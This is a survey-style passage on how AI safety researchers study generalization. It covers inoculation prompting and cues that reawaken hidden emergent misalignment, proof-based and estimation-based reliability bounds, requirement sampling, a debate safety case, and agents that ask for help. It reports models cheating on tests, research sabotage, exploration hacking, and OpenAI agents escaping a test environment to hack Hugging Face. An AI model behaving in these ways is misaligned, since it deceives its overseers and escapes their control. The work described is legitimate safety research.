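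In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific prediction. If the explanation is right, the prompts that best elicit a bad behavior before training should also be the best at keeping the model from learning it. They found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases, including cheating on code and agreeing with users who were wrong. In a fifth case, the method of choosing prompts failed because no prompt made the model cheat before training. Several of those prompts still reduced cheating after training, which the explanation doesn't predict.

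Wichers and colleagues also found that the method was sensitive to wording. One of their prompts told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit emergent misalignment often fail to, perhaps because the original model refuses them. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt will work just because its meaning seems right.

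Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar result in conditions closer to ordinary development. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's own training. When the model learned to cheat on the tests, it also became misaligned in other ways. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't become misaligned in other ways. This is good evidence that context matters, because the researchers changed the instructions and the model kept cheating.

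### A cure or a switch?

Inoculation may also work for another reason: the model becomes just as misaligned as it would have without the prompt, but learns to behave that way only when something like the prompt is present. Ordinary tests leave the prompt out, so they couldn't distinguish this from a model that never became misaligned. Testing with prompts that resemble the training data could help, because they should bring the misalignment back if the model has learned this conditional behavior.

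Dubiński and colleagues found that they often do. After inoculation, the models passed the standard questions. But the original inoculation prompt triggered misalignment again, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Even the model from Betley's teaching control became misaligned when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. That control had suggested that context could prevent misalignment, but some of the misalignment had only been hidden.

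*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports rates for a related method. The researchers put a special word in the inoculation prompts, then tested whether ordinary words would bring the bad behavior back.

| Cue in the system prompt | Misalignment on familiar kinds of question | Misalignment on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
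| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Words like "sandbox" and "simulation" are common in software work, so a customer could trigger the behavior without meaning to. Negating the inoculation prompt also often failed to prevent misalignment, although this varied widely between training runs.

Adding harmless data has the same problem as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. Code-related cues could still bring out misalignment, so a model that seems to recover after 120 good examples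 may still be misaligned on some prompts.

A trigger can be a topic instead of a format. The same group trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. The harmful answers went beyond anything in the recipes.

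Still, a switch doesn't explain all the results. If any distinctive prompt could act as one, Tan and colleagues' placebo and the unrelated instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried should have worked. Both did much worse than relevant prompts. But *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that unrelated prompts could suppress misalignment about as well as relevant ones, and warned that researchers can misread such experiments if they don't control for the difference between training and test prompts. Probably both processes occur, in proportions that depend on the data and the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, but they never saw it disappear completely.

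Researchers have begun to use this evidence to improve the method. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) combines inoculation with other kinds of prompt that don't ask for the bad behavior. When the researchers left out prompts that negated the instruction, the behavior appeared in more situations. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the usual instruction with a learned label that ordinary text can't reproduce. None of 1,040 typed system prompts put the tested model into the state that the label produces. The method worked on some coding tasks but failed on two others. On one of these, the label was an instruction to be mean, so anyone who typed it could make most of the models harass people.

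### Whether safety needs an explanation at all

Some researchers doubt that safety depends on understanding generalization this deeply. They argue that developers can keep relying on experiments, since machine learning has come this far with little theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that early steam engines also came from trial and error, but fatal accidents followed as engineers raised the temperatures and pressures, and making the engines safe eventually required thermodynamics.

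The comparison also supports the other side. In his talk, Hoogland describes a boiler explosion that killed ten people in Norwich in 1817. Parliament responded by recommending wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before anyone had the theory. Inoculation prompting similarly reduced misalignment before researchers agreed on why, and it may be worth using even if some misalignment remains.

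But the developers who first used it had no good way to detect the misalignment that remained. Experimenters later found it by testing prompts that resembled the training data. They tried these prompts because they suspected that the model had learned to misbehave only under certain conditions. Even an incomplete explanation can therefore help developers choose tests. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on legal documents should test it on ethical questions written in legal language as well as in plain English. An outside assessor who hasn't seen the training data can't choose her tests this way, so access to the data may help her more than many additional trials.

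The opposite worry is that the explanation is necessary but out of reach. People who hold this view would put more effort into guardrails and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders as evidence that researchers can partly understand large models, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be intractable. Nothing in the research on emergent misalignment contradicts that concession. Researchers can create this fault at will with 6,000 examples, but after more than a year of experiments they still disagree about whether the model has changed its character.

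## Small networks whose mechanism can be turned into a proof

The explanations of emergent misalignment helped researchers choose tests, but researchers can't derive a failure rate from any of them. For some very small networks, they can. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses descriptions of how such networks work to prove how accurate they must be. The descriptions came from *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reconstruct the algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights.

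### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

The networks were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a single layer and 8,320 parameters. Each one read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and was meant to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible lists. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of the lists.

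A transformer layer uses *attention*, which gives each item in the input a share of influence on the output. The researchers found that each number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller, regardless of position in the list. The network then copies the number with the largest share. In the list 7, 50, 12, 48, the 50 gets about 92% of the attention. In 49, 49, 49, 50, it gets only about 53%, so lists like this should be harder. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

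### From 140 trillion operations to two million

Each proof consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem states that a certain program's output never exceeds the true accuracy of the network it is run on. The calculation runs that program on one particular network. Because the calculation is much longer than the theorem, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

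A program that outputs zero for every network has a very short proof but gives a useless bound. A program that runs the network on all 16.8 million lists finds the exact accuracy, but needs about 140 trillion operations. The researchers used lists of four numbers because this exhaustive check would have been infeasible for longer ones. There are more than $10^{18}$ possible lists of ten numbers.

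Knowing the mechanism allows a much shorter calculation. Because attention averages over the items, the network must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. For 7, 50, 12, 48, the simpler lists keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 48, and use at most one of the other two, so the program only has to check lists with up to three different numbers. Their order hardly affects the network's output, so the program can assume the worst order instead of trying them all. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive check, and still proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

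An even shorter proof also uses the finding that attention grows steadily with the size of the number. It groups together the numbers well below the largest one and counts the whole group as wrong if the network might fail on any of them.

| Method of proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output zero for every network | almost none | 0% |
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
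| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the smaller numbers, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cruder version assumes the worst case for two parts of the network separately, even when no single list could produce both. The better version considers together the effects that depend on the same number. This doubles the certified accuracy for about the same amount of computation. The networks are the same in every row, so the low figures come from weak proofs rather than bad networks.

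The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing a proof, and shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. The accuracy of the explanation also mattered. Some short proofs replace the attention calculation with a single dominant pattern, and networks that fitted this pattern more closely got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. A poor explanation makes the bound loose but can't make it false, because the theorem holds for every network of this design. Nobody can yet grade the competing accounts of emergent misalignment this way.

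### Small errors that add up

An explanation of a network leaves out parts that seem to be noise. In an experiment, a researcher can set such a part to zero and see whether accuracy changes, but a proof has to assume that the part takes whatever values lower accuracy the most.

For example, suppose the right answer leads the next best by 0.5 points, and 100 unexplained parts can each change the lead by 0.01. If their effects are independent and equally likely to help or hurt, they mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.1, so the network's answer is almost certainly right. But if the proof can't rule out that all the effects hurt, it has to allow for a total change of 1.0 and count the answer as wrong.

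Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten their proofs further. The network computes attention by multiplying several matrices. The dominant pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next one, and approximating the whole product by this pattern worked well. Approximating each matrix before multiplying would have saved more computation, and each approximation had only a small error. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. This worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound trivial.

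They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, this is a serious obstacle for large models, since the problem already appeared in a one-layer network.

### Choosing which inputs to cover

An assessor who only wanted the average accuracy would do better to sample than to use a proof. If she ran one of these networks on 10,000 random lists and found eight errors, she could claim with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.86%. The 34-million-operation proof establishes a lower bound of only 95.3%, though with certainty.

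The proof has another advantage, which is that it identifies particular lists on which the network must be right. Let $V$ be the set of these lists. Then for any deployment distribution $Q$,

$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim Q}[x \notin V].$$

This holds whatever the training distribution was. If users send only lists in $V$, the error rate is zero, no matter how often they send each one. When usage changes, the assessor can update the bound by measuring the share of new inputs outside $V$, without labeling any of them. But if an attacker sends only lists outside $V$, the bound is vacuous.

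A developer could use the same kind of proof for situations that never occurred in training. If she could prove that an agent gets the coin wherever it is placed, it wouldn't matter that the coin never moved in training. But she would have to think of moving the coin and define the new levels precisely, and she could then also test the agent on a random sample of them. Testing is much easier for common failures, while a proof or an estimate from the network's internals is more valuable for failures too rare to show up in a test.

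### Outputs too rare to sample

The proofs above leave almost 5% of lists uncertified, so they can't establish a failure rate of one in a million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for good estimates instead of guarantees. They asked how often language models with one, two and four layers would choose a particular token next, given each of eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words.

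The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured these by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs. By the rule of three, that many runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 22,000.

They compared four methods. Two use importance sampling, altering the input text instead of the model. One adjusts each position in the text separately. The other changes one token at a time, guided by a technique adapted from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

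The remaining methods estimate how often the model produces the target without searching for an input that does. *Quadratic logit decomposition* records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This gives the right answer only if the two parts vary independently. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score.

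Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Adjusting positions separately worked better than changing one token at a time on the smaller models, but worse on the larger ones.

But this comparison gave the methods help they wouldn't have in practice. Many of their estimates were zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to give estimates that were too high.

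They also proposed a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in 100 million could be split into eight steps with a probability of one in ten each. The method starts from typical internal activity, keeps the examples closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. It did better than quadratic logit decomposition when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but worse when the score penalized underestimates heavily.

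A safety assessor should usually prefer the second kind of score. An estimate ten times too high may lead to unnecessary testing, but one ten times too low may lead to the release of a dangerous model. An estimate of zero is the most misleading, because it looks like perfect safety. Parulekar and Liu's method also produced some estimates that were far too low, especially on hexadecimal text, where its description of typical activity didn't fit extreme activity.

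Searching for inputs did well in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but some rare outputs are practically impossible to find this way. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output would take too much computation to be feasible, even though anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. A model with a secret trigger might raise a similar problem.

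Wu and Hilton suggest using such estimates to detect a model that behaves well only until deployment. The developer would define a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might meet, then estimate how often the model causes a catastrophe on it. This estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish very small failure rates. By the density ratio argument from the discussion of distribution shift, if no input is more than a trillion times as common in deployment as in the broad distribution, a failure rate of $10^{-15}$ on the broad distribution guarantees a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in deployment. The true ratio may be far larger than a trillion, because if the broad distribution draws tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular 20-token trigger has a probability of about $10^{-94}$.

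### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since tried to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling. Its 2025 progress report, *Competing with sampling*, explains the goal with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold. If each condition holds on one in a million inputs and the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, and three million samples are enough to estimate it. Testing can't feasibly establish that independence, so the Center hopes to show it from the network's weights.

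In 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Center succeeded in a simpler setting, networks with random, untrained weights (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the neuron's average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. This formula needs no samples, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

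Wu and colleagues extended this idea to whole networks. Their method starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them. More detailed versions also track how the distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

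The method did especially well on rare outputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always miss such outputs entirely. However, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

These methods don't yet work for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method leaves out complicated departures from a bell curve, which training can make important. The Center hopes to track these departures using information that a second algorithm gathers while the network trains. By 2025 it had made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained.

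### An explanation that nobody checks

In Gross and colleagues' proofs, a mistaken explanation only makes the bound looser. The Alignment Research Center's approach lacks this protection. *Competing with sampling* describes a network that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that an estimator checks. If its explanation doesn't account for this, the estimator counts those 100 outputs but assumes that the outputs on all other inputs average zero. If 1 means a catastrophe, the estimator would report a failure rate of almost zero for a network that may fail every time, a problem that ordinary sampling would reveal immediately.

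The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a good explanation always exists and that an algorithm could build it during training. The Center's estimator doesn't verify the explanation, and the Center says verifying it would multiply the computation by the number of parameters, which it considers infeasible in practice. An assessor given such an estimate would therefore have to trust the process that produced the explanation, or at least check the estimate against a random sample.

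### Writing down what counts as failure

All these methods need a precise definition of failure. It is easy to define the largest number in a list, but not to define helping someone make a poison. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan that requires a mathematically well-defined function for scoring a model's outputs, though the function can be slow and impractical.

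Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could supply the definition. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether the code contains bugs. This is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would be about GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it. The explanation would also have to cover both the model and the detector.

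The inputs need a precise definition too. In their experiments, Wu and Hilton choose every token independently, so the text is mostly nonsense. They propose generating more realistic inputs with a separate model, but a guarantee would then apply to that model's outputs, which may differ from what users write. The 2026 paper on random networks lists distributions known only through examples as an unsolved problem.

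### Can the methods reach large models?

| Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to find the second-largest of three numbers | 32 | Estimate of accuracy roughly as efficient as sampling |
| Trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers | 432 | No estimate that competes with sampling |
| Trained to find the largest of four numbers | 8,320 | Proof of at least 95.3% accuracy |
| Random weights, four hidden layers | 327,680 | Estimate more efficient than sampling |
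| Four-layer language model | over 25 million | Rough estimates for single tokens |

The first two rows come from the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published in January 2026. The Center's researchers also studied a 10-parameter network and correctly calculated from its weights that its error rate is about 1 in 13,000. In the 432-parameter network, they could work out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do, but most of the others have too many connections for the same approach. The Center would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

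The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to explain. The Center's 432-parameter network is harder to explain than the 8,320-parameter one, partly because the Center sets a higher standard, doing better than sampling, which the 95.3% proof would also fail to meet. The Center's network also applies the same weights ten times in a row, so errors in an approximate explanation have more chances to accumulate.

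The main argument that this approach could scale is that people may not need to understand the explanation. The Center imagines an explanation as large as the network, which only an algorithm could use. If finding it took as many resources as training the network, the total would double, which the Center considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which could keep small errors from overwhelming the result. For random networks of a fixed depth, the Center's method becomes more accurate as the layers get wider.

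The argument against is that trained networks are the ones that matter, and the largest trained network on which the Center has succeeded by its own standard has 32 parameters. The wide random networks avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is explaining the structure that training produces. Typical-case assumptions also weaken the guarantee, particularly if someone has hidden a trigger in the weights, because the errors may then not be typical. In *returning to arc*, the Center's executive director calls its research program "an ambitious bet", and the Center says it is a long way from applying these methods to the most capable models. An assessor can't use them on a chatbot today. A proof is more realistic for a small network with a short list of possible inputs and an exact definition of the right answer.

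## Three proposals for covering what training did not

For systems such as chatbots, which these proofs can't cover, researchers have proposed other ways to handle situations that training left out. A developer could test the model on requirements that weren't used in training, keep training it after release, or teach it to stop and ask when an input is unfamiliar.

### Sampling requirements as well as examples

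*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) begins with a problem from self-driving cars. A car that learns to imitate human drivers can lower its average loss by predicting more precisely where people drift on a wide road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. Human drivers also roll through stop signs. Engineers therefore add separate requirements by hand, such as a full stop at every stop sign, and give each requirement its own test conditions and limit.

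Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat such requirements as random draws from a larger population, in the way that learning theorists usually treat examples. A requirement has a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $D$ of situations, and a limit $\tau$ on the expected loss. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of requirements, the goal is a model $h$ that minimizes

$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big],$$

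the probability of breaking a randomly drawn requirement. They call the framework *Aligned-PAC*, after the standard "probably approximately correct" theory of learning.

A model gets no extra credit here for beating a limit by a wide margin, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. The developer can also give rare hazards more weight than they would have in an average, so a hazard that occurs on one drive in 10,000 can account for a fifth of the requirements.

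The developer trains the model on some requirements and tests it on new ones. For a chatbot, the training requirements might limit how often it helps with poisons in English or malware in French, and a new one might concern forged prescriptions in Polish. If the model learned only the training requirements, it should do worse on the new ones.

### What 14,000 requirements can establish

To measure this difference, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first score how badly a model breaks its requirements. Let $r_t(h)$ be its expected loss on requirement $t$, and let $Q$ be any distribution of requirements. The score is

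$$R(h;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[\max(0,\; r_t(h)-\tau_t)^2\big].$$

The *misalignment gap* $G(h)$ is the score on the whole population $\mathcal{T}$ minus the score on the training requirements. To estimate it, the developer draws $N$ requirements from each source and tests the model on $k$ fresh examples of each. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if all losses and limits lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

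$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that means 14,023 fresh requirements with 20 examples each, or about 280,000 examples, plus about another 280,000 from the training requirements. The network's size doesn't matter, because the developer fixes the model before the test, as with a held-out bound.

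A small gap could mean that the model breaks both sets of requirements equally badly, so the developer also needs a good score on the training set. Even then, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than the half a million examples might suggest, because the score squares each violation. Suppose the model satisfies every training requirement and the estimated gap is zero. The score on the whole population could still be 0.05. That could mean the model fails completely on 5% of requirements, or that it exceeds *every* limit by 22 percentage points, since $0.22^2$ is about 0.05. If each limit were a failure rate of 1%, the model could be failing 23% of the time on every requirement. To rule out exceeding every limit by even one point, the developer would need $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and therefore, by the theorem, 3.5 billion fresh requirements.

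Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an estimator that needs fewer examples in total. It doesn't change how fast the number of requirements grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and they prove that in the worst case no estimator can.

Another of their theorems is more useful for assurance. The developer again draws requirements from $\mathcal{T}$, but accepts the model only if its average test loss is within the limit on every one of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, either the model fails this test or it exceeds the limit by more than a margin $\gamma$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements, provided that she uses

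$$n = \left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil \text{ requirements with } k = \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil \text{ examples each.}$$

This is close to the rule of three, with requirements in place of trials. If each test were infallible, $3/\varepsilon$ requirements would be enough for 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$, as in the table). The theorem needs twice as many because $k$ examples guarantee only an even chance of detecting an excess above $\gamma$.

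| Share of requirements that may fail | Margin | Requirements | Examples for each | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 120 | 139 | 17,000 |
| 5% | 1 point | 120 | 3,466 | 416,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 points | 5,992 | 139 | 833,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 point | 5,992 | 3,466 | 20.8 million |

To pass, a model has to be well within its limits. Suppose every limit is an error rate of 10% and the model's true error rate is 5% on every requirement. With 139 examples for each requirement, it fails any one test about 1% of the time, so it has about a 70% chance of failing at least one of the 120 tests. With 500 examples for each, it would almost always pass.

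A limit of one failure in a million is pointless if the margin allows the model to exceed it by a percentage point. For failures this rare, the developer can do better than the theorem by accepting the model only if she sees no failures. Then $(\ln 2)/\gamma$ examples give an even chance of catching a failure rate above $\gamma$. With 693,000 examples for each of 120 requirements, about 83 million in total, she could show that the failure rate is above one in a million on at most 5% of requirements, though on those it could be anything.

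### Who writes the requirements

All these guarantees are relative to $\mathcal{T}$, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof that the requirements express what people want. A large set of near-duplicate requirements could leave out something important. If every requirement put the coin at the end of the level, "go right" would satisfy them all, and the indistinguishability argument from the CoinRun case would apply to requirements as it did to examples.

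The change is still worthwhile, because people find it easier to name many specific requirements than to write one objective that captures everything. For example, fresh requirements about medical advice or honesty would have exposed the model trained on insecure code, but only if someone had included such subjects in $\mathcal{T}$.

A random draw of requirements is also hard to get. A company with 150 handwritten requirements has no obvious population that they came from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest letting an AI agent write the requirements. A fixed agent with independent randomness defines a distribution, so the theorems apply, but the certificate then covers only the kinds of requirements this agent tends to write. The agent may also share blind spots with the model under test. An agent that adapts to the model's failures could find more problems, but its requirements would no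 longer be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The paper also offers a training method that repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mixture of requirements, increases the weight of those the model still breaks, and finally picks at random among all the trained models. This satisfies every training requirement, on average over the random pick, if some model can meet nearly every requirement with room to spare and each training run comes close to the best model for its mixture. For 100 requirements and a net slack of 0.1, the theorem guarantees this with about 24,000 runs, which is infeasible for a large model. The guarantee also doesn't cover requirements outside the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on some requirements should extend to others, so an assessor can use their framework to check for this kind of generalization but not to predict it.

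### Training that continues after release

Developers who test on fresh requirements have to anticipate what deployment will bring. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, relies less on anticipation. The sketch is for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

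The system is slightly better than people at this work, so people can't reliably judge its answers on their own. In a debate, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a judge rewards the winner. The debaters follow only one line of disagreement, down to a point small enough for a person to decide, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which moves were good. In practice, another model would imitate the human judges.

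The safety case has four main claims.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can | Evidence that they aren't avoiding winning arguments |
| Debaters who play this well are wrong at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of the time | Proofs about the rules of debate, and reliable human judgments |
| After release, the share of wrong answers stays below a slightly higher level $\varepsilon$ | Continued training |
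| A system that is wrong this often can't cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the system is able to do |

Buhl and colleagues base the generalization claim, which concerns behavior after release, on continued training rather than on a theory of what networks learn. After release, the developers still use debate to judge every answer and action, and they regularly retrain the system on the verdicts. If the inputs change and the system starts making new kinds of mistake, the next update should correct them.

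This can limit the total damage because only a certain amount can go wrong between updates. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions between updates, and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the sketch puts the total loss, compared with an aligned system, at no more than the order of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The square root comes from the theory of *online learning*, in which a learner makes a prediction, finds out whether it was right, and adjusts. In many such problems, a good learner's excess mistakes accumulate more slowly than its predictions, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a wrong decision wastes at most one hour of work and updates come every 100 decisions. Leaving out constants, the bound after a million decisions is 100,000 hours, or 10% of the worst possible total. After 100 million decisions,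 it is a million hours, or 1%. The developer doesn't need a density ratio between training and deployment because she never assumes the two are alike.

She does need $\rho$ to be small. If one decision could release a pathogen, the update that teaches the system not to do so comes too late. The same problem arises if a few decisions that are harmless on their own can together do irreversible harm. For the argument about unacceptable harm, Buhl and colleagues therefore treat the remaining errors as if a competent adversary had coordinated them. Suppose the research system takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% are wrong. The case then holds only if no ten actions can do unacceptable harm.

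An offline datacentre makes this more plausible, but there must also be evidence that the containment works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models.

The training signal won't be perfect either, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that come to light in the debate. If the human judges share a bias, the system learns to exploit it, and more training makes this worse. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts. They also worry that a debater could win with an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find, and hope a newer form of debate will prevent this.

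The claim about how well the debaters play has a further gap. A system could avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Nobody yet knows how to show that a system isn't doing this. The question is more precise than whether the system is scheming, though, because it only concerns whether the system is giving up reward. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

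### Can anyone predict the number of mistakes?

An assessor might use online learning theory to calculate in advance how many mistakes to expect. If one of eight rules is correct, a learner that always goes with the majority of the rules still consistent with the evidence makes at most three mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. The lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee for a given set of rules, when one of them is correct, is called the *Littlestone dimension*.

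Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this idea to a language model responding to a forbidden request. They treat each token as a prediction about whether it belongs in the safe response. In 2017, Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under a standard assumption about the limits of computation, no efficient algorithm can approximate Littlestone's dimension to within a constant factor for every set of rules, even when given the complete set. Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes the model will make. They add that attackers face the same difficulty, and that this may favor defenders as long as the safe responses stay secret.

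The theorem rules out only a fast method that always comes close to the exact number, so a fast method could still give a safe overestimate. For example, by the halving argument, a set of a million rules allows at most about 20 mistakes, whatever its exact dimension. The theorem is also about worst-case sets, and the rules that matter for safety may be easier.

It also doesn't prevent an assessor from estimating a failure rate by sampling, and Spelda and Stritecky accept that testing can still be informative. The debate proposal isn't affected much either, because it has developers count mistakes as they occur instead of calculating them beforehand.

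The supposed benefit for defenders is less convincing. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, not an estimate of how many mistakes a model will make. In one of Spelda and Stritecky's examples, a false hint in the question was enough to produce an answer they count as unsafe. They attribute this to the attacker knowing the safe response. But attackers often know roughly what a refusal looks like, and they have found many working attacks without calculating a Littlestone dimension.

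### An agent that asks first

Retraining after a mistake doesn't help if the mistake is irreversible. Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, proposes that an agent should instead recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help before it acts. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on counters that were always clear. If it then finds a vase in the way, its training doesn't determine whether it may knock the vase over, but a person could quickly tell it.

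With Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, Plaut has proved a result about such an agent. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that it avoids catastrophe at step $t$. Its chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

Maximizing this product is much harder than keeping the average error rate low. An agent with a 0.1% risk at every step has less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 10,000 steps. Ordinary learning algorithms try every kind of behavior to find out what works, which in this setting almost guarantees a disaster.

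Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Roughly, it acts alone only when it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar situation. They proved that as the number of steps grows, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. They did not assume that the agent can start over after a disaster or that the range of possible situations is limited.

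The proof depends on strong assumptions. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and an action that is safe in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar ones. The mentor's behavior must also be simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn, which holds, for instance, if the set of possible behaviors has a finite Littlestone dimension. Without some such condition, any agent provably either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof also compares the agent only with the mentor, so the agent may be as dangerous as the mentor.

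The assumption about similar situations is hardest to justify for a neural network, because someone has to decide what counts as similar. Two CoinRun levels that differ only in the coin's position look almost identical but can require different moves. Plaut and others tested agents that could ask for help in CoinRun and in the maze game. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs missed the change. A simple rule did better, in which the agent asks for help if it has worked on a level for a while without finishing it.

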